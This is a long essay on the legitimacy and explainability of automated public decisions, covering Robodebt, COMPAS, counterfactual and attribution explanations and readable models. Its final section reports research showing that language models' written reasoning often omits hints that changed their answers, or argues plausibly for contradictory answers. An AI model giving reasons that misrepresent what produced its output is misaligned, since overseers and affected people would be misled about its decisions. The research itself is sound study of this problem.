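A new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, which reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reported that the commission also found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. How much ministers knew about what they were approving is still disputed. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister, had misled cabinet.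 The national anti-corruption commission cleared him in March 2026. It attributed the failure to misleading advice from his department and found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. Three months later, Beach still wrote of ministerial incompetence. If the anti-corruption commission is right, authorisation failed inside the government, because a minister cannot knowingly approve what officials conceal from him.

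In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the sum as interest for certain group members, including legal costs. The government also promised not to pursue invalid debts against them. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 orders and approved the new terms. These also cover a claim that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers, and extend to people who became mentally ill because someone close to them died after receiving a Robodebt.

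About 125,000 registered claimants will share the robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). An equal split would give each claimant roughly A$3,500, after A$35 million for the firm that funded the lawsuit. Claimants can choose a fixed sum, which the administrators expect to pay between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment. Payments under individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Including refunded and cancelled debts, the total redress comes to about A$2.4 billion.

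The coalition government that ran Robodebt had announced the scheme's expected savings in the 2015 budget, and won elections in 2016 and 2019. The aim of recovering overpayments therefore had about as much democratic support as most government programmes have. But parliament had never made averaged income a sufficient basis for a debt, and winning an election doesn't entitle ministers to collect money that people do not legally owe.

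Parliament could have passed a law permitting the averaging. Robodebt would then have had a much stronger claim to democratic authority, but the woman in the example would still have received a bill for A$6,500. Even so, requiring a law might have helped her, because ministers would have had to defend the rule in public, and any opposition member could have worked out her case by hand.

### Whether existing law is enough

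Calo and Citron argue that cases such as Colorado and Arkansas point to a deeper problem than bad code. An agency that automates can lose its flexibility and expertise, which are largely why Congress delegates power to agencies and courts defer to them. Most earlier writers had asked how to restore fair procedures after automation, but Calo and Citron ask why Congress should be allowed to hand power to such an agency at all. They would keep agencies and let them use software, but only tools that strengthen the case for delegating power to them.

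Coglianese thinks existing American administrative law can largely accommodate automated decision-making. An official who fines a food company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate but need not explain how it works. An agency could likewise justify a learned model by stating its objective, describing the model in general terms and showing that it meets the objective at least as well as the existing process. Coglianese adds that automation can make an agency more faithful to its statute by removing the risk that some of its thousands of officials will shirk or follow their own preferences. It can also add expertise. The US Veterans Administration adopted a model to predict which veterans were at risk of suicide because, as one of its psychiatrists said, trained experts were "no good at it".

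The comparison with a thermometer works because everyone already agrees on what a thermometer should measure, and a separate rule sets the legal temperature. Robodebt's arithmetic was as reliable as a thermometer. If its objective was to recover money, it might even have compared well with the old process, because it raised far more debts than staff ever had. Testing a system against its objective is useful only after someone entitled to choose that objective has done so. Coglianese accepts this, since he requires designers to stay within the agency's statute, and he could fairly say that Robodebt was illegal under existing law, without any need for reform.

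Robodebt doesn't fit Calo and Citron's diagnosis particularly well either, because officials understood income averaging but lacked the legal authority to use it. Arkansas fits much better, but its system would also fail Coglianese's test, because officials who don't know how a system works can't describe it even in general terms. So the two sides would condemn many of the same systems. They differ mainly over how much to expect of existing law. Robodebt favours Calo and Citron on this point, because existing law clearly made the scheme unlawful from the start but took more than four years to stop it.

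Coglianese's position also has less support in American courts than when he wrote. He relied partly on courts deferring to agencies, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still defer on technical matters, but an agency that codes a doubtful interpretation of "income" into its system now has less protection.

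### Whether automation needs a new mandate

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to "democratise AI" by involving the public more widely in decisions about it. Stone and Mittelstadt report that he argues, among other things, that AI creates no new demand for legitimacy, because the institutions that use it were already coercive or because it does not make their coercion more pervasive. A tax office that replaces clerks with a program collects the same tax under the same statute. If parliament properly enacted the statute, it seems odd to demand a second vote on the program.

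Stone and Mittelstadt reply that coercion needs a new justification when the parties or the power change, even if the amount of coercion does not. On their view, Northpointe's role in COMPAS needed a new justification even if courts detained no more people than before.

Robodebt is a useful test of this reply because the creditor stayed the same. The government could already recover overpayments before 2015, but under the scheme it began to assert debts without evidence of what a person had earned in a given fortnight. Stone and Mittelstadt can count this as a new kind of power. Himmelreich might reach the same verdict for a different reason, since unlawful demands against 433,000 people surely made coercion more pervasive. The two accounts disagree about cases like COMPAS, where a company gains influence while the total amount of coercion stays the same. Stone and Mittelstadt seem to be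 right about these cases, because a defendant has reason to care who sets the terms of his detention even if his chances of detention are unchanged.

Their reply still needs limits, because nearly all government software involves outside experts. Stone and Mittelstadt suspect that even GOV.UK Chat, a trial chatbot that used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about British government services, gave the company illegitimate power. That claim is weak if people can still read the website or ring the department. Parliaments that had to approve every such tool would have little time for anything else. It would be better to require approval only when an outsider's choices substantively affect the people subject to a decision, which is close to Stone and Mittelstadt's definition.

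An automated system can also have a mandate without the public taking part directly. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, starts from a method the company Anthropic uses to train its models to follow a written list of principles. He objects that a company that picks the principles makes political choices for everyone else. He proposes that the public draft them through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that developers train every leading model used in the country on the result. Abiri calls this a thought experiment, and it might make general-purpose models more answerable to the people who use them. But principles that general would not settle whether a benefits agency should flag 490 honest people or 980. A parliamentary committee could decide that if it had the error figures, and Himmelreich's scepticism about wider participation is no reason to withhold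 them.

### Which matters a parliament can hand over

The legal scholar Romeo, in *The algorithm, a tool against populist rhetoric*, is more hopeful about what algorithms can do for democracy. She distinguishes four possible uses of algorithms in government: describing the population, predicting the effects of a policy, making decisions such as who receives a benefit, and supervising officials. She considers algorithms unfit for all four if people expect them to make substantive decisions on their own. But she thinks they can strengthen democracy if people and their representatives can understand and select the issues that deserve political attention, control which issues reach decision-making institutions, and evaluate and challenge the results.

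These are good conditions for keeping control, but they do little to identify which matters are suitable for automation. That depends mostly on the meaning of "substantive". Romeo's example of a selection task is a program that picks the recipients of a benefit after the political process has decided the allocation. In practice, the political process rarely settles the allocation completely, as the South African dispute over gifts showed. A parliament could therefore hand over part of the allocation decision while believing the task to be purely administrative.

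Before a parliament hands a task to an automated system, it should ask which choices it has left undecided. Renewing a library card leaves almost none. The fraud model leaves open the cut-off and the consequences of a flag, and Robodebt left open how to work out fortnightly income from annual income. Parliament can make such choices itself or name a minister who must make them publicly. Many members will find this tedious, and most will lack the training to question a vendor's figures without help. But they already do something similar with tax law, where the rates and allowances are almost as technical, and few people would let the tax office's software supplier set them.

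## Why those who decide owe an explanation

In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy under which an AI tool searches foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, so that the department can revoke their visas. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The students saw no evidence against them. The department first cited a 1952 immigration law, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. Congress had passed that law and voters had elected the president, so the policy had some claim to democratic authorisation. But people outside the department could not tell what the tool counted as support for terrorism or what part it played in each decision, so citizens had very little basis for objecting to the policy or defending it.

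### How a system becomes opaque

Lazar traces the opacity of such systems to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. People often run these together, although each needs a different remedy.

A system is secret when somebody knows how it works and won't say, as with Northpointe and COMPAS. A company may want to protect its product, and an agency may fear that people will game the system. A legislature or court can end the secrecy by ordering disclosure. *The contractual vacuum* describes a ruling by the District Court of The Hague that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because its interference with people's lives was not transparent or foreseeable enough.

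A system can be too complex to understand even when everything about it is disclosed. A platform's decision to hide a post may depend on human moderators, several models, the design of the site and data about its users, and no single employee understands how they all fit together. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page document on risks. Lazar points out that any given effect of the model could still have come from its training data, from later adjustments or from the filters around it. Secrecy added to the difficulty, since OpenAI did not disclose what the training data were.

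Inscrutability is a problem specific to learned models. Anyone can follow a rule that raises a fraud score by one point for every R100 a claimant receives. A learned model might instead raise the score at R500 and lower it at R600, and do so only for claimants who moved house in the spring. The pattern may predict fraud quite well, yet even the developers may not know why. Publishing the model would not help, because it contains no readable rule.

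### What counts as an explanation

Lazar defines explaining a decision as giving an audience information that lets it reach a justified understanding of that decision. The information needed depends on what the audience wants to do and what it can follow. An engineer who has to repair a fraud model needs the code. A claimant needs to know which payment counted against her, and a voter needs to know what the agency treats as fraud.

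Lazar distinguishes an "explanation", which tells people how and why a decision came about, from a "mere justification", which tells them why it was permissible. A visa officer might refuse an application because he dislikes the applicant's surname, and a colleague might later discover that the applicant forged her bank statement. The forgery justifies the refusal but played no part in the officer's decision. If the ministry mentions only the forgery, the public won't learn that one of its officers rejects people for their surnames.

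Software makes it easy to produce a justification that doesn't explain the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how a predictive program could recommend the result past officials reached in the most similar cases, while a generative program writes reasons for an overworked official to approve. Those reasons might be legally sound, but they would not tell the claimant why she lost, because the comparison with past cases had already settled the result.

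Explaining a single decision and explaining the whole system reveal different faults. SASSA could truthfully tell the funeral applicant that R3,000 is more than R624, but that wouldn't address her complaint, because she needs to know that the program counts every payment as income. A lender might give every rejected applicant an accurate reason while rejecting people from one district far more often than similar people elsewhere, which no single case would show. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, an opinion piece from 2025, warns that transparency aimed at errors in individual decisions can overlook harms to society as a whole. But a description of the whole system wouldn't show an applicant that the program had used somebody else's bank record.

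### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher makes an influential argument that opacity undermines legitimacy. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He is not worried about machines seizing power, and he sets aside the covert collection of personal data, a privacy problem that would remain even if everybody understood the algorithms.

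Danaher models his argument on one by Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. It runs as follows:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which people should judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at knowing what those outcomes are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
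4. Therefore, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate if authority is concentrated in an elite of the knowledgeable.

Estlund presents rule by experts as a threat to be answered. On Danaher's account, he rejects it because public procedures must be justifiable to people by reasons they can understand. Experts may be unable to give such reasons. An experienced tax inspector, for example, might recognise a false return without being able to say how.

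Estlund had in mind a stable class of people with generally superior judgement. Danaher follows another philosopher, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in dropping that assumption, since a group might know best about only one kind of decision. An agency can then defer to a program for the same reason it might defer to experts, namely that it gets better results. This leads to Danaher's own argument:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
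2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

Danaher fears that public administration could come to resemble an Amazon warehouse as it adopts one useful program after another. Warehouse workers used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture, so a new employee could find things. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, which wastes less space but puts unrelated products side by side. The staff understand the system's purpose, but they can't find anything without it.

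Danaher accepts that governments could in principle build systems people understand, but he thinks commercial and official secrecy, learned models and the habit of building programs on top of other programs make this very hard. He also argues that respect for citizens' equality requires that they can examine the factors behind a system's results, not just know its purpose, though they need not see every technical detail. Some object that the programmers are the real rulers. He answers that a system can develop to a point where even its programmers no longer understand it, and that rule by programmers would hardly be an improvement.

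The claim that algorithms reduce comprehension is too general. It is much more convincing about learned models than about published coded rules, which could be easier for claimants to understand than a welfare office's unwritten habits. The demand for participation also needs qualifying, because ordinary citizens never took part in tax audits. They elected a legislature, and the person under audit could reply. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and he doesn't conclude that algorithmic government is always illegitimate. He accepts that algorithms may catch more tax evaders and perhaps treat minorities more fairly. So a very useful system might be legitimate even if people understand it less well.

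Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only because opaque rulers go on to violate their obligations to the public and the public's rights. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense. If so, the usual standards apply to them with less force, and opponents of rule by algorithm need other grounds.

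Volkov is probably right that opacity matters because of what it prevents people from doing or claiming. The further step, that an algorithm has no duties to break, has little effect on the systems governments use today. SASSA has many obligations, and installing a program that has none does not remove them. Volkov is writing about a political system in which an algorithm oversees government, where it might be hard to find anyone who had broken a duty.

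Other writers offer different grounds for that case. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that authorisation is a relationship between humans, so a human must hold the power whether or not humans judge better. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Sean Donahue argues that rule by the knowledgeable denies a people the chance to achieve something moral together. Both objections would apply even to an algorithm that everyone understood perfectly, so neither shows why anyone owes an explanation. The reason has to come from the duties of the people and institutions that use the system.

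### The publicity requirement

Lazar argues that anyone who governs others when the stakes are high must follow proper procedures and have the right to hold that power. Both conditions, he says, include a publicity requirement, meaning that members of the community must be able to determine whether they are governed rightfully. They can determine this only if those in power can explain how they decide, so those in power owe them explanations.

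The claim that most needs support is that rightful power must be visibly rightful. Part of the case for making procedures visible is practical, since nobody can hold an official to limits without knowing whether she has kept to them. Lazar goes further and says that people who cannot tell whether others treat them as equals are not in a relationship of equality, because a relationship depends partly on how the people in it understand it. This seems too strong, since two employees whose salaries are secret may earn the same without having any assurance of it. But the lack of assurance is enough for Lazar's purpose, because a government can't reasonably ask citizens to take their equal treatment on faith.

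Lazar compares authorisation to hold power with consent. Consent is doubtful if a person doesn't know what she is consenting to. If nobody else knows she has consented, bystanders can't tell a borrower from a thief. And if nobody can tell whether her consent is still in force, it is hard to withdraw. He argues that authorisation has the same weaknesses when it isn't public.

Lazar gives the example of a town that decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. If she were a real constable, her order would give you some reason to obey and passers-by a reason not to interfere. But she can't prove she is one, and neither you nor the passers-by can check. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

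This is a good argument for telling people who holds power over them, but it does less to show that they are owed reasons. The town could solve its problem by handing out badges, and a constable with a badge might still fine only people she dislikes. To show that citizens need reasons as well, Lazar relies on accountability and on a comparison with someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a people governs itself less when its government acts for reasons nobody knows. Citizens have never known the reasons for most of what officials do, but Lazar claims only that deliberately relying on opaque methods makes the problem worse.

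A good explanation is one that a reasonably competent citizen could use to judge whether the power is rightful. Citizens have to make some effort, but they don't need to understand everything. The government doesn't have to send out an explanation with every decision, as long as it can give one when asked. Lazar thinks governments owe explanations first to the political community, because the community authorises the power. A claimant who had no right to the grant may have no complaint about losing it, but everyone else still has a complaint if the official had no right to decide.

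This helps with the worry that people will game the system. If an agency published every sign of fraud it looks for, people would learn how to hide fraud. Lazar suggests that in such cases explanations can go to elected representatives in a secure setting, as they should when the armed forces use AI against an enemy. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with his own standard, because citizens must take the representatives' word for what they saw. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing its objective and error rates and keeping only the warning signs confidential.

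Lazar applies the requirement to private firms that govern, such as large platforms. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) covers more firms by treating those that decide about jobs, housing, education and credit as agents of the public, which sees their outputs but not the compromises behind them. The comparison is loose, because the public does not appoint landlords. But the law forbids landlords to discriminate, and that law has little effect if nobody can find out how they choose tenants.

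### The public and the individual

Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people subject to decisions have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is roughly the ability to put their case to those who decide and adapt their behaviour to the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily leave, and opacity seriously threatens it. She thinks that protecting it requires explaining both what justifies the rules and how they produce decisions, and that the burden of doing so is tolerable.

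The two views lead to different judgments when an agency explains itself well to one audience and badly to the other. If a parliamentary committee receives a full account of the grant software while refused applicants get a one-line letter, the agency has met the duty Lazar puts first, but the applicants can't tell what to dispute. If each applicant gets a clear letter about her own bank account while nobody tells the public that officials set the threshold to save money, Vredenburgh's applicant is fairly well equipped to argue her case, but voters can't judge the policy. Lazar describes Vredenburgh's account as complementary to his, which seems right. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* similarly treats a society's capacity to understand how it is governed as a separate condition of legitimacy, one that individual rights together don't satisfy.

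*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, individuals have no such right. It rejects both a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason. This challenges Vredenburgh more directly than Lazar, because a government can owe the community a general account of its system without each citizen having a right to an account of her own case.

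Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that automated systems sometimes violate duties of consideration owed to decision subjects. The problem then lies in how the decision-maker treats the case, before any explanation is given. On this view, a claimant whom an opaque model flags for fraud may have a complaint that the agency never gave her case proper thought. A letter explaining the decision afterwards can help her discover this but can't repair it.

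Another approach is to ask whether an authority can show the people affected how its decision connects the law with the facts. Abiri cites Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari for the view that a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy when the authority cannot do this. Beckman and colleagues require that a decision serve the lawmaker's ends, that it rest on reasons which tie the law to the individual case, and that people can access those reasons. The police may fine a motorist because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car, even if drivers of sports cars speed more often.

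Apart from any opacity, a risk score is open to the objection that it rests on a person's resemblance to other people. A department could explain clearly that people like you often commit fraud without showing that you did. How serious this is depends on what the score is for. Tax inspectors can reasonably use statistics to choose whose accounts to examine, but not to prove that somebody owes tax. Robodebt involved the same kind of mistake, because it treated averages as proof of debt. Beckman and colleagues would also allow opaque tools, provided that a public institution openly gives reasons for adopting them and that appeals are not automated too.

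### What the public needs to know

Lazar works out what an explanation has to cover by going through the conditions of rightful power one by one. Applied to an automated system, they give a fairly practical list:

- the rule the system applies, including any change someone made so that a computer could apply it;
- the evidence it uses, including the data on which developers trained a learned model;
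- whether it treats like cases alike, for instance whether an otherwise identical applicant of another race would get the same answer;
- whether the result is robust, or would flip after a trivial change in the data or the model;
- which people's choices brought the result about;
- the chain of authority from those people back to the voters.

Some automated decisions are harder to explain than they look. For example, comparing two applications that differ only in the applicant's recorded race can mislead, because a model may use other facts, such as an address, as a proxy for race, and those facts are the same in both applications.

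Robustness matters even when a model is accurate. Suppose two fraud models each classify 9,000 of 10,000 claims correctly. If they never misclassify the same claim, they disagree on 2,000 claims. An engineer could have equally good reason to choose either model, so the result for one claimant in five depends on that choice and not on anything about the claim. Readers couldn't learn this from a published accuracy of 90%. Lazar also wants the right decision to be made for the right reasons. If the law requires proof that someone is at fault, a model that has merely found a correlation can't provide it.

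Lazar illustrates the chain of authority with online copyright. Governments have left much of its enforcement to platforms, which avoid liability for pirated material if they promptly block it. The platforms built programs to detect such material, and they remove too much because they lose little by doing so. In effect they have rewritten copyright law, although nobody authorised them to. Users would not learn this if a platform's only explanation were "our system detected a match".

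Pamuk complains that Lazar and Vredenburgh show that governments owe explanations without asking what makes an explanation good. This is a little unfair to Lazar, given his list, but she is right that facts about a system do not tell people what standard to judge it by. She wants governments to justify whole systems by politically determined standards, in language the public can follow, and to make clear who is responsible for how benefits and burdens are distributed. For "Catch and Revoke", the department would have to state and defend what counts as support for terrorism. That would be more useful than a list of phrases the tool weighs heavily. Lazar's objection to mere justification need not apply, as long as the department also tells the truth about how it used the tool.

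Nothing on the list requires citizens to understand the mathematics of a neural network, and Lazar says explicitly that they needn't. But he asks deployers to show that a system responds to features that matter for the decision, and for a learned model this takes some knowledge of its internal workings. Deployers may also be unable to state the rule a model applies, even when they can state its objective.

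### Accuracy and the opacity of human officials

Alex John London, a philosopher who writes on medicine, has raised an objection based on accuracy. In Lazar's version, a patient can choose between a treatment that doctors can explain and a more effective one that no one understands. Most people would choose the more effective one. If explanation matters so little when a life is at stake, it is odd to insist on it for a R370 grant.

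Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse his wise dictator, but this only reopens the dispute with the instrumentalists. His better reply is that the medical case is special because doctors can test the treatment in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. These conditions often do not hold when a government uses software to predict what people will do. He says that randomised trials could not conceivably be used for pre-trial detention. Researchers could perhaps learn something by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but this would tell them about groups of defendants, not about a particular detained defendant.

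The reply also indicates where a liberal democracy could tolerate an inscrutable model. The model that helps American veterans' doctors find patients at risk of suicide comes close to London's case, because the doctors and the patients want the same thing. A model that flags benefit fraud does not, because the agency saves money by stopping payments, even ones it should have made. In both cases, a claim of accuracy still depends on what the model was trained to predict, which somebody has to disclose. London's example therefore supports tolerating inscrutable models in some circumstances, but not keeping information about them secret.

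The other objection is that human reasoning is opaque too. John Zerilli and three co-authors argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Psychologists have found some support for this explanation. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people tolerate unexplained decisions by judges and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

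Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. When two hospitals are equally dirty, it is not a mistake to want one of them cleaned. Perhaps officials should also explain themselves better.

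Lazar answers that the explanations he wants don't require reading anyone's mind. A magistrate can show which law she applied, what evidence she heard, how she treated similar defendants and who appointed her, whatever she was actually thinking. The deployer of a program can answer the same questions. This largely answers the objection, but it also partly supports Zerilli and colleagues, because if a magistrate needn't account for her neurons, it is hard to see why a deployer must account for every weight in a model.

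There may still be grounds for holding software to a higher standard than people, as Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for certain kinds of situation in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. One plausible ground is scale, since a fault in a program used by every court affects all defendants at once. Another is that stated reasons commit a magistrate in later cases in a way that a score does not. If she says she detained one defendant because he missed two hearings, the next defendant's lawyer can point out that his client missed none. With a learned model, the lawyer can do this only if someone can say truthfully which facts produced the score.

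## Which explanations of a learned model can be relied on

If a model is simple enough, a lawyer can read from it which facts produced a client's score. If it isn't, the deployer can run a second program that computes an explanation afterwards. If the decision came from a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the deployer can have it write out reasons. Any of these methods may produce a clear and sensible explanation. Whether the lawyer can rely on it depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output, and whether anyone can check.

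### A model people can read

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their arrears with other creditors and on how often they have recently moved, and refuses anyone who scores 10 or more:

score = 3 × months of arrears + 2 × address changes

The lender fitted the weights to the records of past borrowers, so this is a tiny learned model. An applicant with two months of arrears and three address changes scores 6 + 6 = 12, and the lender refuses her. She can see both criteria and check the sum herself. If the published formula gives 8 and the lender's computer gives 12, the lender is using a different formula.

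The applicant can see from the formula that a change of address takes two points off her score, but not why. People who move often may miss more payments, but tenants on short leases also move more than homeowners, and a woman who has left a violent partner may move several times in a year. The applicant therefore has reason to question this criterion, and she can do so only because she can see it. A formula with 400 terms would be of little use to her, even if it were just as public.

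### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend a kind of explanation that works for models nobody can read. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the decision. If *x* is the applicant's record, *f*(*x*) the decision on it, and *d*(*x*, *z*) a measure of how far apart two records are, the explanation is the record *x′* given by:

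*x′* = arg min *d*(*x*, *z*), over all records *z* for which *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

The lender looks at every record that would have received the opposite decision and picks the one closest to the applicant's. It needs only to run the model many times, not to understand it. Wachter and her co-authors consider how such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

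The lender can truthfully tell the applicant in the example that it would have accepted her with one month less of arrears, which would have given her a score of 9. It can also truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her with two fewer address changes, which would have given her a score of 8. One fewer would have given her 10, which is still a refusal. The lender chooses which explanation to send, and only the one about addresses reveals the questionable criterion.

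The definition doesn't prevent this, because the lender decides how to measure which change is "smallest". If a month of arrears and a change of address each count as one step, the change in arrears is smaller, at one step compared with two for addresses. If a month of arrears counts as three steps, perhaps because it is harder to avoid, the change in addresses is smaller. The lender can therefore choose a measure that keeps addresses out of its letters.

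Both letters pass the obvious test of faithfulness, which is to make the change and run the model again, but they are incomplete. The lender could send a separate counterfactual for each fact that, if changed alone, would have reversed the decision. This would help the applicant in the example, but not someone with four months of arrears and one address change, who scores 14. Removing the address change would lower his score to 12, which would not reverse the decision, so no letter of this kind would mention it even though it raised his score. A deployer that wants to be candid should therefore also list every fact the model uses.

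### Dividing up the score

Another common method, feature attribution, gives each fact a share of the responsibility for the score. There are several ways to define that share, and they can disagree even about a formula with two terms. For the refused applicant they give these results:

| What the method measures | Arrears | Address changes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more month, or one more move | 3 | 2 |
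| Points compared with an empty record | 6 | 6 |
| Points compared with a typical applicant, who has one month of arrears and no moves | 3 | 6 |

Arrears matter more than addresses on the first measure, equally on the second and less on the third. All three are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. An applicant therefore learns little from a letter that calls arrears "the main factor" unless it also states the comparison used. A lender embarrassed about using addresses will prefer the first measure because it ranks them below arrears.

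With a large model, attribution can also be wrong. Some methods fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour on records similar to the applicant's, and that formula may approximate the model poorly. One can test an attribution by changing the facts it ranks highest and checking whether the score moves more than when other facts are changed. If the attribution ranks arrears highest but the score barely moves when arrears are changed, the explanation is unfaithful to the model.

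Changing one fact at a time to test a model creates unrealistic records, such as an applicant with three recent moves who has lived in the same house for ten years. The model's behaviour on such records is weak evidence of how it treats real people, and a dishonest developer could build a model that recognises them and behaves well on them. Testers therefore need realistic cases and access to the system the lender actually uses, so an independent auditor is better suited to run the test than the applicant.

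### When another model would have said yes

Even a perfectly faithful explanation leaves out why the lender chose this model. Suppose its data scientist built a second model that ignores addresses and refuses anyone with three or more months of arrears. This model would accept the applicant with two months of arrears and three moves, but refuse someone with three months of arrears and no moves, whom the original formula accepts with a score of 9. If both models are equally accurate, the first applicant's refusal depends on which one the data scientist happened to install, just as claimants' outcomes depended on which of the two fraud models was used.

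The letter about arrears would still be true, because it correctly describes the model in use. But it would suggest that her arrears were the problem, when she would have got the loan with the same arrears under an equally accurate model. To correct that impression, the lender would have to tell her what the result would have been under the alternatives. It could run each application through several equally accurate models and have a person examine the cases where their results differ. This costs money, but it would at least stop the lender from presenting the result of an arbitrary choice between models as a finding about the applicant.

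The second model also weakens the lender's case for using addresses at all, because it shows that the lender could predict defaults equally well without them. A letter that explains only the installed model would not reveal this.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should design models people can read from the start when the decisions are important. She thinks that using unreadable models and explaining them afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm.

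The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model. If a simple formula reproduced a complex model's decisions in every case, the deployer could use the formula instead. If it reproduces only 90% of them, it wrongly explains the other 10%, and the people who receive these explanations can't tell whether theirs is wrong. This objection mostly doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because the deployer can check each one by running the model, but they have the gaps described above.

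*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, observes that machine learning developed around tasks like recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm and nobody needs to know why an advertisement appeared. The guide expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever really needs an unreadable model, and criticises most people who use machine learning for not even trying to build a readable one. It gives the example of the Californian wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's secret model. People deciding whether it was safe to go outside could not see how the company arrived at its figure.

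Readable models are not always less accurate, though that is the usual objection to them. The best-known evidence comes from a method for finding short lists of rules, published in 2017 by Angelino, Larus-Stone, Rudin and colleagues. One of their lists predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It did about as well as the secret COMPAS formula. That is a good argument against COMPAS, but COMPAS gets roughly a third of defendants wrong, so a model can match it without being very accurate. Because the list is readable, anyone can see that it counts a defendant's youth and sex against him, and can object.

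Whether a readable model is less accurate seems to depend mostly on the data. When the records already consist of meaningful columns, such as months of arrears or number of convictions, a short formula can capture much of the pattern. If many different models are equally accurate, a simple one may well be among them. Readable models are harder to build for photographs, speech and free text. Nobody has written a page of rules that recognises a tumour in a scan as well as a large neural network does, although Rudin offers examples from healthcare and computer vision where she thinks readable models could replace unreadable ones. Most decisions about benefits and credit rely on records with meaningful columns, so deployers should have to build the readable model and publish the difference in accuracy.

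Suppose a readable model is half a percentage point less accurate than an opaque one. It would make 50 more mistakes on 10,000 applications, but every applicant could check her own result. Some would find errors in their records that an accuracy test would miss. The data scientist shouldn't decide alone whether this trade-off is worthwhile, for the same reason that she shouldn't choose the cut-off for a fraud model alone.

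### Reasons a language model writes

Rudin's advice doesn't help an agency that wants to use a language model, because nobody can understand such a model by reading it. The model can write fluent reasons for its answer, either before giving it or when asked afterwards. An official may find these more convincing than a table of attributions, since they look like a colleague's reasons. But the model learned to write them from human text, and they can resemble a good explanation without having any connection to what produced the answer.

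Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer by changing something in the question and checking whether the reasons reflect the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning usually left it out, mentioning it in 25% of cases for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

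In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, which suggests that the answers came from a leaning towards "yes" rather than from the arguments. This happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

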